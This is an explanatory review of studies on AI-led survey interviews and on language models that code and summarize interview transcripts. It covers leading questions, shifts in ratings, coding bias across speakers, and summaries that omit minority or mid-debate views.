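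The wording of a follow-up can supply part of the answer. For example, "Is that because of the economy?" suggests a reason, while "Why do you think so?" lets respondents give their own. An AI may also ask several questions at once. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 15 university students by voice about their use of AI tools, and classified all 428 of its turns. The AI was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question had more than one. Students often answered only the first, so the order of questions within a turn could decide what they talked about. Requests for an example or more detail made up 4.9% of all turns.

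The AI's reactions can also influence a person's answers. More than a quarter of the turns that Zhang and colleagues classified were bare acknowledgments, which several students found repetitive. But after one student described how companies might use AI, the interviewer praised the examples and added that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes". The praise encourages the student to keep talking, but the added remark endorses a position the student had not yet taken, and a student who then agrees may only be going along with the interviewer. Zhang and colleagues recommend that an AI affirm a person's effort without evaluating the person's opinion.

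Finally, when the AI stops can affect the answers. The last subject discussed is likely to be the freshest in the respondent's mind when she gives her rating. Stopping early can cut off second thoughts, and one of the 15 voice interviews ended while the student was still engaged. If an interview goes on too long, people who want it to end may say whatever ends it. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) read the transcripts of AI interviews that participants had rated worst and found that repetitive questioning was the most common failure. One participant complained of hearing the same question for the sixth time.

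### An experiment on immigration and tariffs

Austin and colleagues tested whether an AI interview changes the answer that follows it. In December 2024 they recruited 2,243 US adults online and assigned them at random to five groups. The study used two rating questions, each on a 7-point scale. One asked how far people agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they met certain requirements, and the other asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States.

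| Group | What people did on each subject |
|---|---|
| Rating only | Gave a rating |
| Rating, then fixed question | Gave a rating, then explained in writing why they held that position |
| Rating, then AI | Gave a rating, then answered the AI's follow-ups |
| AI, then rating | Answered an open question and the AI's follow-ups, then gave a rating |
| AI only | Answered an open question and the AI's follow-ups |

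The AI's instructions were to probe for reasons, feelings and openness to counterarguments, with at most three follow-ups and no leading questions. Every group except the last gave the ratings a second time, after some questions about personality and politics.

People who gave their first rating after the AI interview supported legal status more strongly, by 0.35 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), than the other three groups with ratings, whose first rating came before anything else on the subject. Austin and colleagues found no such effect for tariffs. The AI interview therefore didn't raise every rating, and a correction worked out for one question could be wrong for another.

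Follow-up questions can lead people to change a rating they have already given. Among people who gave a rating first, those the AI then questioned were 13 percentage points more likely to change their immigration rating when asked again than those who only gave ratings, and 8 points more likely to change their tariff rating. People asked the fixed "why?" question were 6 and 3 points more likely to change these ratings, though the 3-point difference could be chance.

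On average, ratings moved slightly toward the ends of the scale. Austin and colleagues measured how much further each person's second rating lay from the midpoint than the first. AI follow-up increased this distance by 0.064 points for immigration (interval 0.007 to 0.123) and 0.045 for tariffs (0.02 to 0.090). The fixed question increased it by 0.057 for immigration and 0.024 for tariffs, but both intervals included zero. These effects are tiny on a measure that could run from −3 to 3, and most people did not change their ratings at all. The AI and the fixed question had similar effects on immigration, so the cause may be having to justify an opinion rather than the AI itself. Either way, the effect would make a population look slightly more divided than it did at first.

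People also explained themselves more fully to the AI, writing more than twice as many words as in reply to the fixed question and giving 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Which reasons they gave depended partly on whether the AI questioned them before or after their rating. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if questioned after, and protecting jobs if questioned before. The two orders differed detectably for 22% of the 41 reasons that Austin and colleagues tracked, compared with about 5% expected by chance. When a study counts people's reasons, the counts therefore depend partly on the design of the interview.

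Austin and colleagues used a language model in two ways to count the reasons. When the model summarized a whole group's interviews, it identified the main reasons well but was wrong about how common they were. For people who supported legal status, for example, the summary listed family and humanitarian concerns as highly common and the lack of a criminal record as only moderately common. When the model labeled the comments one at a time, family and humanitarian concerns appeared in 13.5% of cases and the lack of a criminal record in 48.6%, making it the most common reason. The researchers checked 300 of these labels and found 4 clearly wrong and 16 doubtful, so the count is much more trustworthy than the summary. Other automated summaries of interviews can make the same error.

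The experiment appeared as a conference draft in June 2025. Kennedy, Litman and colleagues, nearly the same team named in a different order, still list it as a working paper on their project page.

### What the experiment can say about the cause

The group whose immigration views moved differed from the others in more ways than having talked to an AI. It also began with an open question instead of a rating. Just before the rating, a short preamble told people that they had now discussed the issue and thought it through, and asked them to summarize their thoughts. Any of these differences, or the extra minutes of reflection, could have moved the answers.

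An additional group could have separated these explanations by answering the same open question and a few fixed follow-ups in writing, reading the same preamble and then giving a rating. If that group's ratings had also moved by 0.35 points, reflection would explain the shift, rather than the AI's particular questions. Austin and colleagues cite some evidence against reflection, an experiment by Jack Blumenau in which giving reasons had limited effects on political attitudes, though the setting was different. The two rating questions also differ in form, since only the one on immigration has people agree or disagree with a statement. If a friendly conversation makes people readier to agree with whatever comes next, only the answers to that question would show the effect.

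There was no group with human interviewers either. Human interviewers might have moved people just as much, in which case the shift would come from interviewing in general. It would then be part of c in the error model, and replacing human interviewers with an AI would not change it.

Open persuasion by the AI is unlikely to have moved people's answers. A language model checked the transcripts and flagged the AI for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their views in about 5%. On closer reading, many of the flagged pushbacks were harmless requests for examples. The AI broke its instructions in about half of the interviews, but in over 95% of those it did so by asking two questions at once. A little over 60% of the people who got a double question answered both parts.

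If the shift was about equal for everyone, comparisons between groups would still be valid. Austin and colleagues ran 588 tests for differences in the shift by party, personality, education and other traits. The interval excluded zero in 22 of them, or 3.7%, which is no more than chance would produce. Two of those 22 tests found that the AI interview raised Democrats' support for legal status by 0.23 points more than other people's, and that it moved their tariff ratings 0.26 points in the negative direction relative to others'. With so many tests, neither result means much alone. But an experiment needs far more people to detect a difference between two groups' shifts than to detect the shift itself, so the study may have missed moderate differences.

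Whether the shift is an error is also disputed. A rating given in a few seconds reflects whatever came to mind first, while one given after ten minutes of discussion reflects more considerations, but ones that an interviewer helped choose. Austin and colleagues write that researchers have no clear answer about which is the true attitude. A researcher may prefer the quick rating for predicting how people will react to a headline and the slower one for learning their considered judgment, but cannot treat the two as interchangeable. If a survey used plain ratings one year and AI interviews the next, support for legal status could seem to rise by a third of a point even though nobody had changed their mind. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary of the experiment, says researchers should treat an AI interviewer as both a tool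 for measuring attitudes and a possible source of changes in them.

### Leading questions, affirmation and candor

The clearest evidence that an AI's wording can lead people to accept an answer they didn't give comes from a NORC study, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that probed their open answers in different ways. Some chatbots sorted answers into categories during the conversation and asked people to confirm them. These chatbots sorted moderately well but erred slightly toward recording categories that did not apply, because respondents tended to agree with the chatbot's reading, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This tendency makes it harder to catch an AI's mistakes by asking respondents to check them, since a mistake the respondent has confirmed looks like a verified fact.

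How often an AI interviewer leads people appears to be a stable trait of the particular system. Ivey and colleagues ran five published AI interviewer designs on the same language model, GPT-5.4 mini. Each design interviewed 30 people on each of three subjects, 450 people in all, and also interviewed simulated participants played by another language model. Across the 15 combinations of design and subject, the number of leading questions in the simulated interviews had a correlation of 0.98 with the number in the real ones. For supportive remarks, the correlation rounded to 1.00.

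Much of an AI interviewer's manner therefore comes from the instructions and software around the model, and it hardly depends on whether a person or a simulation is answering. In the error model, it behaves like the interviewer's own error, b, rather than noise. Researchers can also use simulations to measure a design's tendency to ask leading questions before they interview anyone. One limit of the finding is that the same AI judge counted leading questions in both sets of interviews, although it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Another is that Ivey and colleagues did not measure how far leading questions moved anyone's answers.

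The underlying model also affects how an AI conducts interviews, and a more capable model is not necessarily a better interviewer. For *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration. They had written and tested their instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5. In trial interviews with the same instructions, GPT-5 lost track of the conversation and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o.

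The evidence on candor is mixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews years of research suggesting that people are franker about sensitive subjects in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. If this holds for AI interviewers, it would reduce the part of the shared error that comes from wanting to look good in front of a stranger. But the review also describes a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more personal information to chatbots that were more conversational, and also gave them slightly more socially desirable answers. Making an AI interviewer warmer and more humanlike may therefore restore some of the pressure to look good that people feel with a human interviewer.

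Participants' comments about their interviews fit both findings. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) conducted 422 AI interviews with French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and many who preferred the AI to a person said that it did not judge them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 5 of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or evaluating them. Another student felt no need to give deeper answers, for much the same reason. The absence of a human listener may therefore make people more honest but less thorough. These comments are participants' impressions and do not show whether their answers were more accurate.

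Affirmation is the least-tested step. None of these studies randomly varied the AI's praise or agreement while keeping its questions the same, so the effect of affirmation on answers is still unmeasured. Such an experiment would be easy to run because an AI, unlike a human interviewer, can be set to leave out all praise and agreement in a random half of its interviews.

### AI-led and human-led interviews compared

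The most direct comparison is a small study, *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 41 university students in Copenhagen to an AI or to one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. All the students used the same chat window and were asked questions from the same guide about times when they had needed help with their studies.

| | AI-led | Human-led |
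|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 20 | 21 |
| Average questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Average characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| People who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected 65% more text than the human interviewers, mainly because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question and they took 39. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Answers were equally relevant in both groups, and the data rule out a difference of more than about a tenth of a point. The comparison of specificity is much less precise, and the human interviewers could be better by up to 0.7 points or the AI by up to 0.4. The AI was a small model with 7 billion parameters that ran on the researchers' own computers, so these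 results don't show the best that AI interviewers can do.

Only people interviewed by the AI skipped questions. They may have felt less obliged to reply to a machine, or grown tired of its follow-ups, which in 7 of the 20 interviews ran to the maximum of 44 questions. If people skip the questions they find uncomfortable, the AI's results will lack those answers. The experiment was too small to tell whether they did, since only five people skipped anything.

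Other comparisons of interview quality give similar results. Geiecke and Jaravel had trained sociologists conduct interviews face to face and online, and a separate team of sociologists graded those interviews alongside ones conducted by an AI. The AI's interviews scored nearly as high as the experts'. In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) compared 121 AI interviews with 1,271 human ones and found that the AI interviews were richer in information and more candid but weaker on cultural and emotional subtlety. They did not assign people at random, so the two sets may also differ in who took part and what they discussed. Wuttke and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that AI interviewers perform about as well as student interviewers but obtain less rich material than experts do.

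These results make AI interviewing look workable, but they provide little evidence about shared error because they are based on the length, detail and relevance of answers. An interviewer who steered everyone toward the same opinion could score well on all three, as long as people explained that opinion at length. To find out which way an interviewer shifts answers, researchers would have to ask both groups the same rating question afterwards and compare the averages, as Austin and colleagues did with their five groups. They would also need many more than two human interviewers for individual biases to cancel out.

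### The interviewer's questions as clues to the answers

An interviewer who adapts to people also leaves traces of their answers in the questions. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) show how strong these traces can be in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. They trained programs to detect depression from interview transcripts, some using only the participants' words and others using only the interviewer's.

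The transcripts came from three collections. In DAIC-WOZ, 189 Americans talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer with 191 set phrases that a person in another room controlled. E-DAIC has the same format, but Ellie ran automatically. In ANDROIDS, human interviewers spoke with 116 Italians and kept their prompts to a minimum. Watawana and colleagues tried two kinds of program on each collection, one based on keywords and one based on a language model that uses context. They scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect score.

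On the data used to tune them, the programs scored at least as well from the interviewer's words as from the participants', with one exception. The gap was widest in the Italian interviews, where the contextual program scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. In DAIC-WOZ, the keyword program scored 0.88 and 0.85, respectively. The exception was the contextual program in E-DAIC, which scored 0.65 from the interviewer's words and 0.67 from the participants'.

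Results on fresh interviews, which give a fairer test, were mixed. Watawana and colleagues report that in E-DAIC, programs given only the interviewer's words matched or beat the others. The contextual program scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words, against 0.40. In DAIC-WOZ, the keyword program still did slightly better with the interviewer's words (0.62 against 0.59), but the contextual program did much worse (0.53 against 0.68). The Italian collection had no separate set of fresh interviews. The interviewer's words therefore often revealed who was depressed, but not with every program or in every collection.

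Because the script branches, Ellie's questions can give clues about whether a person is depressed. Ellie asks people whether they still go to therapy, and only those who say yes are asked whether they find it useful. A program that sees only this second question can infer that the person is in therapy and guess that they are depressed, without learning anything about how depressed people talk. In both Ellie collections, the keyword program relied mainly on three such questions and largely ignored more clinically important ones, such as those about symptoms.

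An AI interviewer that writes its own follow-ups chooses almost every question based on how it interpreted the previous answer. If it tends to take remarks about duty as remarks about religion, it will ask both religious people and people who are dutiful but not religious about their faith, and the word "faith" will appear in both groups' transcripts. A human coder or a program that reads the whole conversation may then count the AI's question as evidence of what the person values. Removing the interviewer's turns before coding would only partly prevent this, because the dutiful person will still have spent several minutes answering questions about faith.

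## How automated coding and summarizing change what is reported

After the interviews, researchers code thousands of transcripts to turn them into data they can count. A coder reads what a person said and assigns it to a category, such as "mentions religion", or gives it a score. A language model can do this if researchers supply the text, a definition of the category and perhaps a few worked examples. Summarizing turns many statements into a paragraph or a short list of themes. Both coding and summarizing can distort a study's results even if every interview went perfectly.

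### How coding errors change a measured share

Suppose 1,000 people describe what guides their decisions, and 200 of them mention religion. An AI coder reads every transcript and decides whether religion comes up.

| | AI marks "religion" | AI does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person mentioned religion | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Person did not | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The 80 wrongly marked transcripts are false positives, and the 40 missed ones are false negatives. The AI classifies 880 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly, but it reports that 24% of people mentioned religion when 20% did. With 40 false positives instead of 80, it would have reported exactly 20%, even though 80 transcripts would still be misclassified.

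Let p be the true share, s the proportion of true cases that the coder finds, and f the proportion of other cases that it wrongly marks. Then

measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. The formula does not include the number of interviews, so coding 80,000 transcripts would still give 24%. The errors of many human coders would partly cancel out, as interviewers' errors do.

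Even a low rate of false positives greatly inflates the reported share of a rare view, because nearly everyone is outside the category. If only 2% of people had mentioned religion, the same AI would report 11.4%, and 98 of the 114 transcripts it marked would contain no mention of religion.

If s and f are the same for two groups, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (s − f), which is 0.7 here. The difference shrinks, but the group with the higher share still measures higher. If the error rates differ between the groups, the order can reverse. Suppose 20% of city residents and 24% of villagers mention religion. In both places, the AI wrongly marks 5% of the people who don't mention it. But it finds 90% of the mentions in the city and only 60% in the villages, where people use expressions it does not recognize. It then reports 22% for the city and 18% for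 the villages.

Researchers often judge a coder by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the proportion of its marks that are right (160 of 240, or 67%, in the example) and the proportion of true cases it finds (80%). The F1 score in the example is about 0.73. F1 is more informative than plain accuracy when a category is rare, because a coder that never used the category would be right nearly every time and still have an F1 of zero. But F1 does not show whether a coder marks too many cases or too few, or whose answers it gets wrong.

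### Errors that depend on the speaker

Errors of this kind appeared when AI coded interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, where researchers had asked Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts what they hoped for their eldest child. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) examined 2,407 of these interviews. Trained sociologists developed codes from a close reading of some transcripts and applied them by hand to 789 interviews. The study compared the AI's coding with theirs on 19 of these codes. An "ambition" was a concrete goal, such as becoming a doctor, while an "aspiration" was a hope about values, such as living with dignity, and could be religious or secular. Other codes recorded whether parents had the money and knowledge to help, or relied on God.

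Ashwin and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. These models are more than three years old and far weaker than current ones. The journal version, published online in 2025 and in print in August 2026, also covers Llama 3 and reaches much the same conclusion. Ashwin and colleagues gave the models answers machine-translated into English, with detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code, and had them explain their reading of each answer before labeling it.

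The alternative was iQual, a method that Ashwin and Rao had developed with others. It trains a small statistical model for each code, using only interviews the sociologists had coded. The researchers kept 200 of these interviews out of iQual's training and tested every method on them.

| Method | Labels matching the sociologists' | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 96.9% | 0.54 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 90.9% | 0.41 |
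| Llama 2 | 85.4% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 85.1% | 0.27 |

The percentages look high because most codes do not apply to most answers. The F1 scores give a more sober picture, including of iQual.

All three language models applied most of the codes too often, and they overused some more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as common in gpt-3.5-turbo's. Anyone relying on gpt-3.5-turbo's coding would have thought these parents' hopes for their children were much more secular than the sociologists' coding showed.

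Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether each method's errors were related to traits of the speaker, such as refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. iQual's errors were related to these traits in one code out of 19, about what chance would produce. The language models' errors were strongly related to them in many codes. For example, in the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their children. That difference disappeared in gpt-3.5-turbo's coding, which instead made low ambitions seem more common among parents whose eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this, and iQual's larger sample weakly suggested the opposite.

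The test favors iQual somewhat, because it treats the sociologists' codes as the truth and iQual learned from those same sociologists. If they had consistently misread refugees, iQual would have copied the mistake into every record and passed, while a model that read refugees correctly would have looked biased. Errors by the models are a more likely explanation for the apparent bias, because the models were weak and their training data barely covered this population.

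### How often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, measured how often coding errors change what researchers conclude. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of the choice of model, instructions or settings. The study repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science, such as judging whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models with several versions of the instructions produced 13 million labels.

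The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of AI labels, and counted how often the AI labels led to a different conclusion.

| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
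|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. It fell from about 50% for the smallest models to 31% for the best. Moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by almost 14 percentage points, but moving from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5.

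Nearly all the improvement came from missing or reversing fewer real differences. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences as often as the smallest Llama model's, and more than three times as often as random labels. Errors unrelated to the groups should rarely create a difference between them, so many of the models' errors probably fell more heavily on one group, as in the example of the villagers. Baumann and colleagues also found that on several tasks the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than random errors would have at the same F1 score.

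Some of the excess may be real differences that were too small for the human labels to confirm. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When results from human labels fell just short of that threshold, results from AI labels often fell just over it, and the rate of false differences there approached 70%. But errors remained common well away from the threshold.

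Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average. Among the best models' correct findings, hardly any came within 10% of the size found with human labels. Even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions, and on one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of doing so. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. Coding people's values is probably more like judging ideology than detecting humor, since it also depends on what a speaker means by words that other people use differently.

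The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so today's best models may do better. The lack of progress on false differences is still a reason for caution, because a model can get better at reading texts while its remaining mistakes stay concentrated in one group.

### One configuration or many

Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and instructions showed a difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A dishonest researcher could therefore try several combinations and publish the most convenient result. Because results vary with these choices, honest researchers who choose differently will often make different mistakes.

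Suppose 20 teams each study a difference that does not exist, and each team's AI coder has a 26% chance of reporting one anyway. If every team uses its own model and instructions, and their errors are independent, about five teams will report a difference, and anyone who reads all 20 papers will have doubts. If every team uses the same model and instructions on similar texts, nearly all of them will correctly find nothing about three times in four. The rest of the time, nearly all of them will report a difference, and the 20 papers will look like strong confirmation. The expected number of false reports is the same either way, but they are hard to recognize when the teams share a configuration.

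A standard configuration prevents researchers from trying several and reporting only the one that gives the result they want. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose several configurations before they begin and report the results from all of them, which keeps the variety and removes the temptation to pick a favorable result. As with AI interviewers, using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on similar text may misread the same people in the same way.

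### How selection and merging shape a summary

A coder's decisions leave a record that someone can check one transcript at a time. A summarizer also decides which statements to include and which to merge as if they meant the same, but the summary leaves no comparable record of those decisions, because no list exists of everything it should have contained.

Selection can change the meaning of even a single interview. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction connected with his family. The summary left out the success and described his whole life as revolving around addiction. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, which a model summarized as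 "hatred for white people".

To look for patterns behind such cases, Subbiah and colleagues compared the wording and emotional tone of each summary with the original interview. They also reran the models with the speaker's race and gender stated in the instructions. The content and themes the models chose varied with race and gender, and some of the differences reflected stereotypes about men expressing emotion. Such problems may be harder to notice in a report on thousands of interviews than in a single summary, because the report's readers never see the individual stories.

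Merging has its largest effect in thematic analysis, where an analyst gives passages short labels and then groups the labels into themes. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) used this method on interviews about family life in Denmark from the 1950s to the 1970s. An AI system and an experienced researcher each analyzed the same five interviews, split into 291 segments.

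| | Human analyst | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of themes | 19 | 10 |
| Median number of labels per theme | 18 | 29 |
| Labels in the largest theme | 54 | 148 |
| Largest theme's share of all grouped labels | 14% | 32% |

The order of the AI's work helps explain the result. It first built themes from 12 randomly chosen labels. It then took the remaining labels one at a time and either placed each in an existing theme or set it aside. It considered adding themes only when 20 labels had accumulated, and under its instructions it could add them only for patterns that the existing themes did not cover. Early themes could therefore absorb labels that might otherwise have formed their own themes.

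Some labels fit their theme's title poorly. A theme called "Struggles in Education" included labels for economic hardship and children's limited access to healthcare. A theme about the impact of feminist movements included a label for not taking part in feminist activism. Someone who saw only the titles would not learn about the hardship or the limited healthcare, and could count a person who stayed out of feminist activism as evidence of the movements' impact.

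This comparison does not show that AI systems in general produce fewer themes. The model, Mistral 7B, is small enough to run on a researcher's own machine, and a different procedure might have left more themes separate. Only one person did the full human analysis, and another analyst might have stopped at ten themes. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), both the human analyst and a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced five themes.

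The five themes differed between the AI and the human analyst, however. Markelius and colleagues had interviewed 31 disabled university students about getting support from a robot or a voice assistant. Agreement between the AI's groupings and the human's was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groupings. The human had a theme about power and control, and the AI spread those remarks across three other themes. Only one person analyzed the interviews, so it is unclear whether two humans would have agreed more closely.

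One student in this study worried that robots might have hidden agendas, "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The human analyst's label named ableism (prejudice against disabled people), while the AI's label mentioned only bias and discrimination. The AI's wording is reasonable, but it merges ableism into a broader category and so omits the form of prejudice most specific to the people in the study. A program that compared the labels' meanings ranked this pair among the three most similar that the researchers examined, so a similarity check would have passed it.

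### Whose views get lost

When a model summarizes many people's opinions at once, it has to leave some out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines whether unusual opinions are left out first. The researchers asked Americans ten questions about technology and public policy, with 300 people answering each, and had 18 models summarize the answers. To look more closely at minority views, they collected 1,000 answers on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing people's lives.

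The measure of representativeness runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well a summary captures one person's opinion. A small program assigns the score. It was trained on the judgments of 3,600 people, each of whom wrote an opinion and then rated a summary that someone with that opinion might read.

The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. In one analysis, they were the opinions of people who thought they differed from most Americans. In the other, they were answers that software picked out for their unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart public discussion of race. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored than the rest.

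| Question | People who saw themselves as a minority | Answers with unusual content |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 on average |
| AI's effect on people's lives | About 0.02 | 0.04 on average |

When the researchers formed random groups of the same relative sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size did not explain the shortfall. The two definitions mostly identified different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many people who felt alone in their views held fairly common ones but expressed them hesitantly, while people with unusual arguments often did not know their arguments were unusual.

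These gaps are modest. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality. The scoring program agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of about 0.48), and it may itself give low scores to opinions that were rare in its training data. The study also included no summaries written by people, who might neglect the same opinions. But every model scored lower on the opinions of people who saw themselves as a minority, and most also scored lower on unusual content. Replacing one model with another, or averaging several, would therefore leave much of the gap.

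The scores do not identify who was left out or why. Parliamentary debates allow a closer look because the record names every speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. A speaker whom the summary omitted or confused with someone else got a low score.

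The usual measures of summary quality miss such mistakes. To show this, Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste of money. A summary that swapped the two men's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard measure of similarity, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

In the real debates, speaking order had the largest effect. Two Claude models covered early speakers best. The small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late speakers and often left out the middle of a debate. Speaking order affected GPT-5 much less. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because written answers to a survey question are shorter than speeches.

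Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, especially if few people write in those languages online, and members of left-of-center parties fared better than others. The party differences came mostly from omission rather than misquotation. The language result is less certain, because the software that compared summaries with speeches may work less well in smaller languages. Speakers of other languages also fared worse when the models worked from official English translations, some of which may have lost part of the original meaning.

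In a survey, the effect of order is the easiest of these to neutralize. Researchers can shuffle the transcripts so that no group's are in the middle more often than another's, and summarize them several times in different orders. Shuffling does not help people whom the model neglects because of their language or politics, since changing the order of the transcripts does not change those traits.

### Ways to lose less

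Telling a model to be fair may not be enough to make its summaries fair. When Cunningham and colleagues told the model to give all speakers equal attention, the effect of speaking order did not change significantly. The effect shrank when the model first summarized each speech separately, under headings such as the issue, the speaker's position, the argument and the proposal, and then combined the results. It shrank most when the model also summarized all the positions, all the arguments and so on before writing the final text. Differences between parties and languages persisted.

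A more thorough approach is to combine people's opinions with a mathematical rule instead of leaving that step to the language model. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews, where critics openly contradicted one another on some aspect of about 40% of the films. A model first reduced each review to verdicts on up to seven aspects, such as the plot and the pacing. The rule then found the set of verdicts that disagreed least with all the reviews taken together, and a language model wrote up the result. This method worked consistently well across models. When models instead resolved the disagreements while writing, some strong ones, including GPT-5, did about as well, but others did much worse.

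The choice of rule still decides how much a minority counts. Suppose five critics like a film's plot and four dislike it. If the rule minimizes total disagreement, the summary will call the plot good, because that contradicts four critics rather than five. If the rule instead minimizes the largest disagreement with any single critic, "good" and "bad" are equally poor choices, and the summary will settle on a compromise such as "mixed". But this second rule would also give "mixed" if 999 critics liked the plot and one did not. Reporting the counts avoids both hiding a large minority and exaggerating a tiny one.

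Counting first is also a safeguard for interviews. In the immigration experiment by Austin and colleagues, an AI summary misjudged which reasons were most common, and labeling the comments one by one corrected it. But labeling errors like those in the confusion table carry over into the counts, so researchers need a sample of human codes to correct them. Interviews about values also lack a ready list of aspects like plot and pacing, so someone has to choose the categories, and the counts leave out any view that fits none of them.

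### Human coders also disagree and leave things out

Human coding is a less reliable standard than these comparisons imply. In two of the tasks that Baumann and colleagues repeated, five people judged whether each online message was polite. Their agreement was 0.26 for one set of messages and 0.38 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Baumann and colleagues set aside texts on which human coders disagreed, so their results compare AI with people on the clearer cases. Researchers coding a full set of messy interviews would have a less reliable standard.

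Experts can rate AI labels highly when they do not know who produced them. Jeldtoft and Yousef had two researchers rate the labels that the AI and three human coders gave to five interview segments. On a 5-point scale, the AI's labels scored 3.4 for covering what the person had said, compared with 3.1 for the humans' labels. The AI's written reasons for its labels scored 3.8, compared with 2.7 for the humans' reasons. Five segments are too few to establish that the AI is better, and a fluent explanation may impress a reader more than it should. But the same small model that merged so many themes did at least about as well as the human coders at labeling individual passages, which suggests that researchers could use it for labels and group the themes themselves.

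Some disagreement between AI and human codes is unavoidable because the text or the category is ambiguous. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much when the categories run from low to high. Two new human coders get the same instructions as the AI, and the researchers count how often these coders depart from the agreed answer. If the AI is one category off in 30% of cases and the new coders in 20%, the method multiplies 30% by 20/(20 + 30). It attributes the resulting 12 percentage points to the task and the other 18 to the AI. It treats errors of two or more categories separately because they do more harm to later analysis.

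The formula is a rough guide. If the AI and the humans erred equally often, it would still attribute half of the AI's errors to the AI. It also counts a mistake as ambiguity if people and the AI both tend to make it, although both might be wrong in the same direction. But it gives researchers a reason not to demand that an AI match one set of human codes perfectly, since a model that did so would also have copied those coders' quirks.

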